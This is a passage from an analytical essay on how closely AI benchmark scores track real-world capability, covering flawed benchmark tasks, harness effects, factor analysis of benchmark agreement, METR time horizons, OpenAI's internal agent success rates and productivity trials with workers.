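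Some of these faults can raise scores. Some tests check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution passes. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review by agents.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro is too high to come from sound tasks alone. A score of 80.3% means 587 solved tasks, but if 200 tasks are broken, only 531 sound ones remain. The best model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. It may have guessed an unstated requirement, passed a lax test or reproduced the original solution from memory, and the score does not show which. Even a sound test can pass code that maintainers would reject. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examines this problem.

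### Wrong answers in FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of original maths problems that typically take a researcher in the relevant field several hours. The model submits its answer as a short computer program, and the answer is checked automatically. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which describes the corrected version of 12 June, puts the figure at 42% after human review. Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12.

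Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's posts, reports that scores rose on the corrected version but the ranking of the models stayed broadly similar. Digital Applied (2026) infers from the higher scores that models had lost points for correct answers under the old answer key.

Even with a stable ranking, the errors could mislead someone looking for a break in the trend. Anyone who plotted scores from the old version until June 2026 and from the new version afterwards would see a jump caused only by the switch. The old scores alone would have levelled off well below 100%, however good the models became.

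OpenAI's access to FrontierMath may also affect its models' results. OpenAI commissioned and owns the benchmark's 300 core problems. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI can see these problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set for which it receives only the questions. The holdout set is therefore a better basis for comparing OpenAI's models with those of its competitors, though this access doesn't show that OpenAI trained its models on the solutions.

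### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 99.9% in another, on the same games and under the same scoring rule. The two runs also used different reasoning settings. With reasoning set to its maximum in both harnesses, ARC Prize recorded 62.7% and 98.6%, so the harness explains nearly the whole gap.

The standard harness keeps none of a model's plans from one turn to the next, except what the model wrote in its notes. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game afresh at every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves as the record of the game grew. When OpenAI let Sol keep its reasoning and summarise long histories, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

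ARC Prize argues that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, which also treats models from every company alike. OpenAI wants tests to use the settings that its customers use. Each harness measures a different combination of abilities. Astra's score of 62.7% reflects how well it learns a new game while relying on notes, and its score of 99.9% reflects how well it does so with OpenAI's memory features. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, while the one with memory features is better for estimating what Astra can do in a product. The latter is arguably also a fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their plans after every move.

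The choice of harness also affects how much reasoning seems to help. Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% across reasoning settings in the standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% in the other. A researcher who saw only the second set of results might conclude that reasoning hardly helps, when the scores had almost no room to rise.

ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI at these games. But in the more generous harness, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize still doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and are much less open-ended than the real world.

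### Why do different benchmarks agree?

The best defence of benchmarks is that their scores rise and fall together, which faults peculiar to a single test wouldn't produce.

Factor analysis is a method for finding out how few underlying abilities could explain such agreement. In its simplest form, it treats each score as a combination of one general ability and whatever is peculiar to the test:

score = loading × general ability + remainder.

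When test scores and the general ability are both on a standard scale, a test's loading is its correlation with the general ability. If two tests share only the general ability, the correlation between their scores is the product of their loadings. A maths test with a loading of 0.8 and a coding test with a loading of 0.9 should correlate at 0.72. Two maths tests with loadings of 0.8 should correlate at 0.64. If their actual correlation is 0.85, they share something besides the general ability, and the analysis may include a second factor, which we could call mathematical ability.

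Kearns applied this method to language models' scores on 19 short reasoning and language tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and a single factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared.

Kearns believes that this factor is mainly a stand-in for model size. A school with pupils aged six to 16 shows how that could happen. The older pupils read better, do harder sums and jump further, so scores in reading, arithmetic and the long jump will all be correlated, and factor analysis will find a strong general factor that is largely age. To see whether arithmetic and the long jump are related for any reason other than age, we would have to compare pupils of the same age.

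When Kearns adjusted the scores for model size in this way, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains some of the agreement, but much of it remains. Size also accounted for slightly less than half of the variation in the dominant factor, so calling that factor a stand-in for size is a slight overstatement.

The number of abilities is harder to determine. Kearns's preferred model, which allows for size and assumes an S-shaped relationship between ability and score, has three main factors instead of one. They account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. But Kearns found almost the same three factors without allowing for size, which suggests that they come mostly from the S-shape assumption.

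### Are benchmarks of paid work any different?

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined whether "economic" benchmarks measure anything that ordinary tests miss. Zhu took scores for 421 model configurations on 12 benchmarks from a public leaderboard on 6 July 2026. A configuration is a model with a particular reasoning setting, so the same model can appear more than once. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work or tasks that use software tools, including GDPval, which tests the quality of professional work, and a benchmark of banking procedures. The leaderboard's operator tests every model in the same harness, which avoids the problem with the two ARC-AGI-3 scores. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

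Every pair of benchmarks had a positive correlation, and the average was 0.79. Such strong agreement gives some support to indices like the ECI.

Zhu first tested whether economic benchmarks measure a separate ability. If they do, their scores should have something in common beyond what they share with other benchmarks, and so form their own factor. Because small patterns can appear by chance, Zhu kept only factors larger than random numbers would normally produce in a table of the same size. One general factor passed but no separate economic factor did, so by this test the economic benchmarks don't measure a distinct ability.

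Zhu then hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. If all 12 benchmarks measured a single ability, the average of the 11 should predict the hidden scores about as well as a more complex model. The average explained 77% of the variation and three factors explained 81%, a small gain but one unlikely to be due to chance. By this test, a single number doesn't fully summarize the economic benchmarks.

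These verdicts are compatible, because with only 96 configurations a second ability has to be fairly large to stand out from random noise, while even a weak one can slightly improve a prediction. Three factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks better, so the improvement wasn't specific to the economic ones. But the single average did better with methods that use decision trees, which fit these data less well.

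Overall, benchmarks of paid work rank models in much the same order as academic ones. This could mean that exam questions are a good substitute for testing models on real work, or that the benchmarks of paid work are themselves just exams. Correlations among benchmarks can't settle which is true, because we would expect them in either case.

### What agreement can't show

Release date has the same effect in Zhu's data as age does in the school. It accounts for about half of the variation in the general factor (*R*² = 0.505). Adjusting for it reduced that factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, although with so few configurations the true reduction could be anything from zero to about 33 points. Zhu doesn't treat the effect of release date as an error, because newer models benefit from real advances in data and training. But developers may also have trained newer models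 more heavily on benchmark-like tasks, and we can't separate the two explanations using release date.

Even when benchmarks rank models consistently, they can give a misleading growth rate. Zhu cites a related study that used benchmark scores to build a quality-adjusted price index for AI. Leaving out the benchmarks with signs of contamination hardly changed the ranking of the models (a correlation of 0.998), but it moved the index by 0.49 log points a year, or a factor of about 1.6, which is a large difference for anyone looking for a break in a trend.

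Both of Zhu's tests compare benchmarks only with each other. If a class of children who had just arrived from Brazil took 12 tests in English, their scores would probably agree well, and factor analysis would find a strong general factor that largely measured their English. AI benchmarks might likewise agree because most of them use self-contained, easily scored tasks. Researchers can find out whether this is so only by comparing scores with performance outside the benchmarks. Bean and colleagues found that only 31.2% of the articles they reviewed compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

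## How well does benchmark success carry over to real tasks?

Giving AI agents real work directly tests whether they do as well outside benchmarks as their scores suggest. METR tried this on a small scale in 2025. By November 2026, OpenAI and Google had published success rates for tasks their own staff hand to agents. In nearly all of these comparisons, agents do worse on the real work, but estimates of the shortfall vary greatly, and people disagree about whether it is growing.

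### Messy tasks

When METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, it acknowledged that it was unclear how the rapid growth in capability corresponded to real-world impact. Agents at the time couldn't reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant, which requires much less skill than many of the programming tasks they could complete.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* listed several ways in which its tasks were easier than real ones. Software scored every task, so agents rarely had to make sensible value judgments. They never had to coordinate or compete with anyone. Few tasks required them to economise on a limited resource, and few penalised a single mistake. An engineer who moves a shop's customer records to a new database during business hours faces all these difficulties. Software can't measure whether customers will like the new system, her colleagues are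 editing the same records, she has paid for only a few hours of server time, and one wrong command could delete customers' orders.

METR rated its longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, with one point for each factor present. The average task scored about three, and none scored more than eight. METR thought that writing a good research paper would score between nine and 15. Each extra point was associated with a drop of roughly 8% in the success rate, after adjusting for task length. If that relationship held from METR's average task to a research paper, it would eliminate most of an agent's success rate, but a linear extrapolation that far outside the data is unreliable.

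METR also split the tasks into a messier half and a tidier half. Models did worse on the messier half, but they weren't obviously improving more slowly on it. The success rates are now out of date, because the best model in that comparison was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% time horizon of about an hour.

Nathan Witkin, in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, treats the lack of realism as a nearly disqualifying flaw. He argues that even the 80% time horizons are easy to overinterpret because many of the tasks are so unlike real work. Low success on messy tasks supports him on how capable models are, but it doesn't rebut METR's claim about how fast they are improving, since a model can be poor at messy work and still improve at it as fast as at tidy work. However, the messier half of METR's tasks was only a little messier than the rest, so its finding about the trend may not extend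 to jobs like the engineer's.

METR's other check gave outside contractors and AI agents a handful of real requests from METR's own code repositories. The contractors took five to 18 times as long as the repositories' maintainers, who already knew the code. The agents did about as well as their time horizons predicted if METR used the contractors' times, but much worse than predicted if it used the maintainers' times. A fix that takes a maintainer ten minutes might take a contractor between 50 minutes and three hours, so an agent with a one-hour horizon could easily fail at what its users consider a ten-minute job. The check used too few requests to do more than illustrate this problem, but the problem comes up again in the much larger data from OpenAI.

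### Would a maintainer accept the code?

A bug fix can pass its tests and still be unwelcome. It might duplicate code that exists elsewhere, ignore the project's conventions, or break something that the tests don't cover. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* looks at how often this happens. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it.)

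Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 fixes by AI agents. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had previously accepted, and approved only 68% of them, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided each agent's approval rate by 68%, so an agent with a 34% approval rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

The adjusted scores were about 24 percentage points below the scores from the automatic tests. Roughly half of the test-passing fixes by agents released between mid-2024 and late 2025 wouldn't have been merged. The adjusted scores also rose about ten points a year more slowly, but the statistical evidence for this was weak.

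The comparison is slightly unfair to the agents because they had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor whose fix is rejected gets comments and tries again. Some of the rejected fixes would probably have been approved after one round of comments. That round would still have taken a maintainer's time, which the benchmark score doesn't include.

### Experts and clients as judges

GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, extends the comparison with human work well beyond programming. Professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years of experience, wrote tasks based on their own jobs, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts in the same occupation then compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. The main score is the percentage of comparisons in which the model wins or ties.

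Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model at the launch, with about 48%. GPT-5.2 scored 71% that December, and GPT-5.4 scored 83% in March 2026. Because ties count in the model's favour, a model whose work was always exactly as good as the professional's would score 100% if the experts declared a tie every time, and about 50% if they always picked a winner at random. A score of 83% therefore shows that the model's work is rarely worse than the professional's, but doesn't show that it is usually better.

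The Remote Labor Index, by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, came out a month after GDPval and gave a very different impression. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had done for money, including animations, architectural plans and small video games. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. Reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. Manus, the best agent at launch, succeeded on six projects (2.5%).

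GPT-5 scored about 39% on GDPval and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. The Index's freelance projects are longer, but length can't explain most of the difference. On METR's curve, a model with GPT-5's horizon of a little over two hours should complete about a fifth of tasks that take people 11.5 hours.

The kind of work is a better explanation. GDPval tasks come with complete instructions and usually end in a document, spreadsheet or slide deck, which a language model can produce largely as text. Many of the freelance projects require the agent to inspect what it has made and correct visual errors, such as a staircase in a floor plan that leads into a wall. METR's time horizons are also far shorter for visual computer use than for software. The tests also have different standards. A model can do well on GDPval despite a few terrible attempts if its work is as good as a professional's most of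 the time, but a client who commissions a single animation needs that one to play.

Both tests imitate paid work, but in late 2025 the results of either one would have been a badly misleading guide to the results of the other. A newer model could do far better than GPT-5 on the Remote Labor Index without contradicting anything here, because a 2.5% score leaves so much room for improvement.

### Can anyone tell when an agent has failed?

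Most of these tests judge only one attempt per task, which makes the shortfall in reliability harder to see. When Rabanser and colleagues ran agents repeatedly under changed conditions, the agents performed fairly well when a tool stopped working. Their performance suffered more when a user worded the same request differently, which happens constantly at work but almost never in a benchmark.

An agent's unreliability matters less when someone can check its results easily. Suppose an agent has an even chance of success each time it attempts a task. If a program can check the results, the owner can run the agent four times and have a 94% chance of getting at least one solution that works. If a lawyer has to check the results by reading four contracts from start to finish, the extra attempts may cost more than they save. Benchmarks consist mostly of tasks whose results a program can check quickly,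 so they mostly cover the work in which unreliability does the least harm.

### Research tasks that require judgment

Verifiable tasks are also the easiest for developers to train models on. Epoch AI found faster progress since 2024 on three measures, but warns that these mainly cover programming and mathematics, and that progress in other areas may not have sped up in the same way.

METR added some tasks of this other kind to its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. In one, models design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers grade the designs. In another, models score philosophical arguments, and METR compares their scores with people's. According to Newsroom America, which summarises MIT Technology Review's account, METR's staff considered none of the models' evaluations useful, and the models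 scored the arguments less well than people did.

The same article also has a more favourable result. METR grades the designs against a bar, and rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while the models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Both results can hold only if a design can clear the bar without being useful in practice, just as a job applicant's sample evaluation could earn an interview without being one the employer would run.

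The best models improved noticeably within a year at a task that requires judgment, although they hadn't yet produced anything METR wanted to use. We can't convert two verbal grades into a doubling time to compare with the trend on verifiable tasks. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

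METR has also tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, an open-ended problem that a computer can score. It is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 steps, a 33-fold speedup that averages about 4% per step. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six models a version of the code that people had already heavily optimised, and up to $10,000 per run.

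METR estimated that a 1% speedup takes a person about 16 hours, including time spent on ideas that don't work. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500, so a person with the agents' budget should achieve a speedup of about 4%. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. The much newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%.

METR sums up such results as an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. The six models had horizons between zero and $3,300, although METR stresses that its estimate of the human cost is very uncertain. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but that many weren't very original. Automatic scoring evidently isn't enough to make a task easy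 for AI agents, which here also had to come up with ideas that dozens of skilled volunteers hadn't already tried. Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released, METR (2026) used a low-budget version of the speedrun and a set of rated conceptual arguments to test whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic.

### What agents do at OpenAI

OpenAI has much more data on real tasks than any outside tester because its researchers use coding agents all day. It first published success rates for this work in *Research acceleration* in September 2026 and extended them to October in a November update. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI estimated both the task lengths and the success rates.

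Success rates differ widely between kinds of work, which the averages don't show. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Rates for narrower categories differ even more.

| Kind of task | Success without human help |
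|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve finished models | 25% |

An agent that monitors a training run mostly has to read numbers and report anything odd. Writing the code that serves a model to users requires fitting new software into a large system, where a mistake may only show up later. Both are programming-related work, but a single average or time horizon is little help in predicting how an agent will do at either.

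These differences also make the trend harder to interpret. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed what they delegate as the agents improved, according to the Russian outlet iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Suppose monitoring made up 10% of the tasks in March and 40% in October, and the rest were serving code. If the success rates stayed at 79% for monitoring and 25% for serving code, the average would rise from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents.

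The bias could equally go the other way. People who find that an agent handles their easy requests tend to try harder ones, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers were assigning longer and more complex tasks. Sorting the tasks by length removes part of this effect, but a three-hour task in October may still be harder than a three-hour task in March, in which case the figures understate how much the agents improved.

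Success rates also depend on what counts as a success. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention. The Rundown AI notes that the September charts left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If 40 out of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 40 clearly failed and 20 were uncertain, such a chart would show a success rate of 50%, while the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. OpenAI changed its method for the November update, so the figures in the two reports aren't directly comparable. Its researchers also say that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct.

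Despite these problems, the rise from March to October is too large to dismiss. Success roughly doubled on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones, in work that nobody had designed as a test. The agents are still a long way from doing research alone. In September, people still rarely used them for high-level planning, and Infobae reports that researchers at Anthropic told METR that AI mostly assists their work rather than contributing autonomously.

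### Is the gap 33-fold?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses the data from OpenAI to argue that benchmark-based horizons are badly misleading. He estimates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes. Google DeepMind published a similar chart, covering a single period, when it released its Gemini Argon model, and Naam puts its 80% point at about nine minutes. He calculates that benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long as his figure for OpenAI and 41 times as long as his figure for Google, and he finds a gap of more than a hundredfold for the original *AI 2027* scenario.

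Naam's figures imply benchmark-based 80% horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI's agents and six for Google's. METR didn't measure these horizons, so Naam derives them from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the rule of thumb of five points per doubling. The longest 80% horizon on METR's chart, as he describes it, is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Dividing that by 16 minutes gives a 15-fold gap. The gap for the October agents was probably larger because they were newer models, but a five-point error in the index would double or halve any estimate based on it.

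Researchers sometimes give an agent an ambiguous or impossible request, and sometimes the agent's tools break. METR tries to remove such tasks from its suite, so Naam raised OpenAI's success rates to allow for them. This makes his 16-minute figure longer than the unadjusted data would give, but he says none of his overall conclusions depend much on the adjustment.

The size of this adjustment matters a lot at an 80% success rate, however. Suppose 15% of real requests would fail regardless of their length. To succeed on 80% of all requests, an agent must succeed on 94% of the rest, because 0.80/0.85 ≈ 0.94. On the curve reconstructed earlier for Claude Opus 4.5, where the log-odds of success fall by 0.41 with each doubling of task length, raising the success rate from 80% to 94% requires tasks about ten times shorter. So a moderate share of such requests would create a tenfold gap even if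 the agent were as good on the remaining requests as it was on the benchmark. The same 15% would make the 50% horizon only 1.8 times shorter.

METR's hours are those of a skilled newcomer. If OpenAI's are those of a researcher who already knows the code, part of the gap comes from who was timed rather than from how the agent performed. Naam argues that newcomers and experienced researchers should differ by at most tenfold, which is too little to explain a 33-fold gap. That is true, but the difference could explain much of the gap. Adjusting for the five-to-18-fold difference that METR found between contractors and maintainers would reduce it to between about two- and sevenfold.

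We can't simply apply all of these corrections at once, because Naam has already adjusted for hopeless requests and it isn't clear how familiar OpenAI's imagined person is with the code. But the corrections show that the factor of 33 includes the choice of an 80% threshold and the difference between two kinds of human worker, so it doesn't measure only how much worse AI agents are at real work than at benchmarks. Still, for someone at OpenAI deciding whether to hand over a one-hour job and stop thinking about it, Naam's 16 minutes is more useful than a benchmark horizon of nine hours. OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on the tidier tasks in METR's original suite.

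### A fixed gap or a widening one

If benchmark and real-task horizons grow at the same rate, even a large gap between them can mean only a short delay. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, since 2⁵ = 32. If horizons double every 3.6 months, agents will do on real tasks in 18 months what they do on benchmarks today. Benchmarks would then overstate what agents can do now but show the right growth rate, and any acceleration on benchmarks would appear in real tasks 18 months later.

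Naam claims that the gap is widening. If the benchmark horizon doubles every *a* months and the horizon on real tasks doubles every *b* months, a gap that starts at *G*₀ will after *t* months be

*G*(*t*) = *G*₀ × 2^(*t*/*a* − *t*/*b*).

With *a* = 3.6 and *b* = 7, the benchmark horizon grows about tenfold in a year and the real one only 3.3-fold, so the gap triples each year, from 33-fold now to about 100-fold after one year. Agents would then need 35 months, not 18, to do on real tasks what they do on benchmarks today. The benchmark trend would overstate the speed of progress as well as its level, which is a far more serious problem for anyone who uses the trend as an early warning.

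Naam's evidence is that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. Four months is a short period, and a shift in which tasks researchers delegate could easily distort the result. The result also depends on the 80% threshold, as we can see by fitting a rough METR-style curve to OpenAI's four published figures. The calculation below treats the two-to-four-hour tasks as 2 hours 50 minutes long and the four-to-eight-hour tasks as 5 hours 40 minutes.

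| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1 h 34 min | 5 h 39 min | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5.0 months |
| 80% | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

The bottom row is a long extrapolation, since none of the four figures is for tasks shorter than two hours. It is close to Naam's 16 minutes only by coincidence, because his figure includes his adjustment and this one doesn't. Even so, agents improved more on long tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve and limited the growth of the 80% horizon.

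OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to TechRadar. By the five-point rule, that is a doubling every 3.7 months. Growth on real tasks matched this pace at a 35% success rate, but was somewhat slower at 50% and much slower at 80%. If the 50% row is right, the gap at that success rate widens about 1.9-fold in a year, which is substantial but slower than in the example with a seven-month doubling time.

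One possible explanation is that the agents have become much better at hard problems but still fail a roughly constant share of easy ones because of unclear requests, broken tools or careless mistakes. That would fit Rabanser and colleagues' finding that reliability has improved more slowly than capability. Part of the widening gap would then have little to do with the models' skill, and better tools and clearer instructions could close that part quite suddenly.

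The pattern could also come from a change in the requests. If researchers began to trust agents with harder short tasks, success on short tasks would rise less than the agents' ability, and the 80% horizon would seem to stall. OpenAI could separate the two explanations by saving a random sample of the requests from March, along with the code from that time, and giving them to each new generation of agents. If the new agents still failed at the same easy requests, Naam would have a strong case that benchmark scores are improving faster than agents' reliability on real work.

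## Do more capable models make workers and teams more productive?

A model can help workers more or less than its score when working alone would suggest. Someone who catches its mistakes can benefit even if it fails many real tasks on its own, but a model that rarely fails may hardly help if it does only a small part of the person's job. Researchers therefore have to measure the benefit by watching people work with the model.

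### A ten-week project

Suppose a software project takes ten weeks, four of them spent coding. The team spends the other six agreeing on what to build, reviewing one another's work and testing it with customers. If a model makes coding three times as fast, coding takes 1.3 weeks and the whole project takes 7.3, or 73% of its former time. This is Amdahl's law again, with *f* = 0.4 and *s* = 3. If the next model doubles the speed of coding, the project takes 6.7 weeks, and even instant coding would leave six. The second model therefore saves only a quarter as much time as the first.

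The calculation assumes that the code needs no extra attention. If the team spends a week finding and fixing the model's mistakes, the project takes 8.3 weeks. A model reliable enough to make that week unnecessary would save more time than one that coded twice as fast.

People also change what they work on when they have AI. METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for her data. If it takes her one hour instead of ten, she is ten times as fast at that task. But she would never have built the dashboard without AI, and a plain chart might have served her almost as well. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) calls such projects "Cadillac tasks".

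METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. The lower figures may also be too high. METR's staff, who know how badly people have misjudged such gains in the past, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked at the public work of two people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain, and concluded that both were exaggerating.

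### Giving people different models

To find out whether better models help people more, a researcher has to vary the model and keep the work the same. Ali Merali, an economist at Yale University, has done this twice.

Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, randomly assigned 300 professional translators to work alone or with one of 13 language models. The most heavily trained model used a little over 100 times as much computing power in training as the least. Participants translated short English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, and each text took about ten minutes without AI. Other translators graded the results, and participants earned a bonus for high grades.

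Each tenfold increase in training compute cut the time per text by 12.3% and raised the grade by a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. The 12.3% is based on the average saving in seconds, while an analysis of proportional changes in the same paper gives about 9%. Translators who were slower on a test without AI saved 21% per tenfold increase, and faster ones saved only 5%. Programming may be different, since Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that less experienced programmers use AI most but experienced ones get the productivity gains.

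The closest thing to a replication is Merali's own second experiment, which again used 13 models. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers tasks of about 25 minutes, such as revising a financial report or analysing a product test. People with a model earned 81% more base pay per minute than people without one. Each year of progress in the models cut task time by about 8%.

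The 8% may not come entirely from better models. Merali's analysis counted the people without AI as having a model from November 2022, so part of the effect may come from having AI at all. Also, when he compared models by training compute, a tenfold increase cut the time by about 6%, which he couldn't statistically distinguish from no effect.

Even at face value, 8% a year is small compared with the growth in benchmark results. At METR's long-run rate, a model released a year later has a time horizon 3.6 times as long. The comparison is loose, because METR tests tool-using agents on software tasks, whereas Merali's participants used a plain chatbot for office work. On tasks that involved outside tools, such as making a project chart and emailing it, the yearly improvement was about 5% and could have been zero. The agents of 2026 can carry out many of those steps themselves, so this result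 is especially likely to be out of date.

Merali's most surprising result is that people's answers on the analytical tasks were no better when they used stronger models, even though the models' own answers improved. Experts' grades for answers that the models produced alone rose by half a point per tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged more than 6 out of 7. People averaged 3.5 without AI and about 4.3 with it, whichever model they had. People using AI improved the weakest models' drafts and made the strongest models' drafts worse.

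A grade of 5 or more doubled a participant's pay, so laziness is a poor explanation. Many of those with the best models would have earned the bonus by submitting the model's answer unchanged. They may have failed to recognise a good answer, or given the model worse instructions than Merali did. The translators produced better work with better models, so users don't always limit the quality of the work in this way. When they do, the model's score when working alone can nearly double without improving the work the client receives.

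### METR's two trials with programmers

METR's trials compared programmers' work on their own projects with and without AI. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers, who brought 246 tasks from mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

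The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). The tools date from early 2025, before most programmers used agents, so the slowdown is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026. The developers' mistaken estimates are still a good reason to distrust surveys.

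In August 2025 METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers (interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the new ones (15% shorter to 9% longer).

METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those it surveyed held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

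Suppose a developer has one 20-hour task like that and nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5%. AI cuts her total from 38 hours to about 19. If she keeps the 20-hour task out of the trial, METR measures a saving of 5%. But without AI she might never have attempted that task, in which case a saving of 19 hours overstates her gain.

Some developers also worked on something else while an agent ran, and found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks AI probably did speed programmers up by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) starts from an overall speedup of about 6% and reaches 20% with assumptions chosen to favour a large effect.

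The first trial may have had the same problem on a smaller scale. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls withholding tasks that felt too important or daunting to do without AI. The change from a slowdown to a probable speedup is consistent with better models, but with so much selection, we can't use the two trials to calculate how fast uplift is growing.

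### A company that set out to double its output

Records of ordinary work avoid this difficulty because nobody has to give up AI. However, AI use in these records isn't randomly assigned, so the enthusiasts who use it may differ from other workers.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month to 44.3.

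AI probably caused only part of this rise. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted changes that affected the whole company in the same month. Their main estimate is a 46% increase in output. Two methods that compare adopters only with developers who hadn't yet started using AI gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

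The additional pull requests seem substantive, since their median size grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer working time explains at most a fifth of the gain in output. AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect could have been due to chance. This fits METR's finding that AI slowed developers on mature projects.

The company's developers submitted 3.1 times as many pull requests in total, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Human reviewers commented on about 21% of pull requests, down from 39%, and still approved about half without comment. Engineers didn't undo a larger share of merged changes, so there is no sign of a sudden collapse in quality. However, that measure wouldn't reveal code that works but is hard to maintain.

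He and his colleagues consider their estimates an upper bound for the industry because this company was keen on AI and did not limit spending. Its bill for one coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month.

### From code to releases to users

After a pull request is merged, the code still has to be released before customers can use it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) traces the gain beyond merging, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, whose work AI was less likely to have affected.

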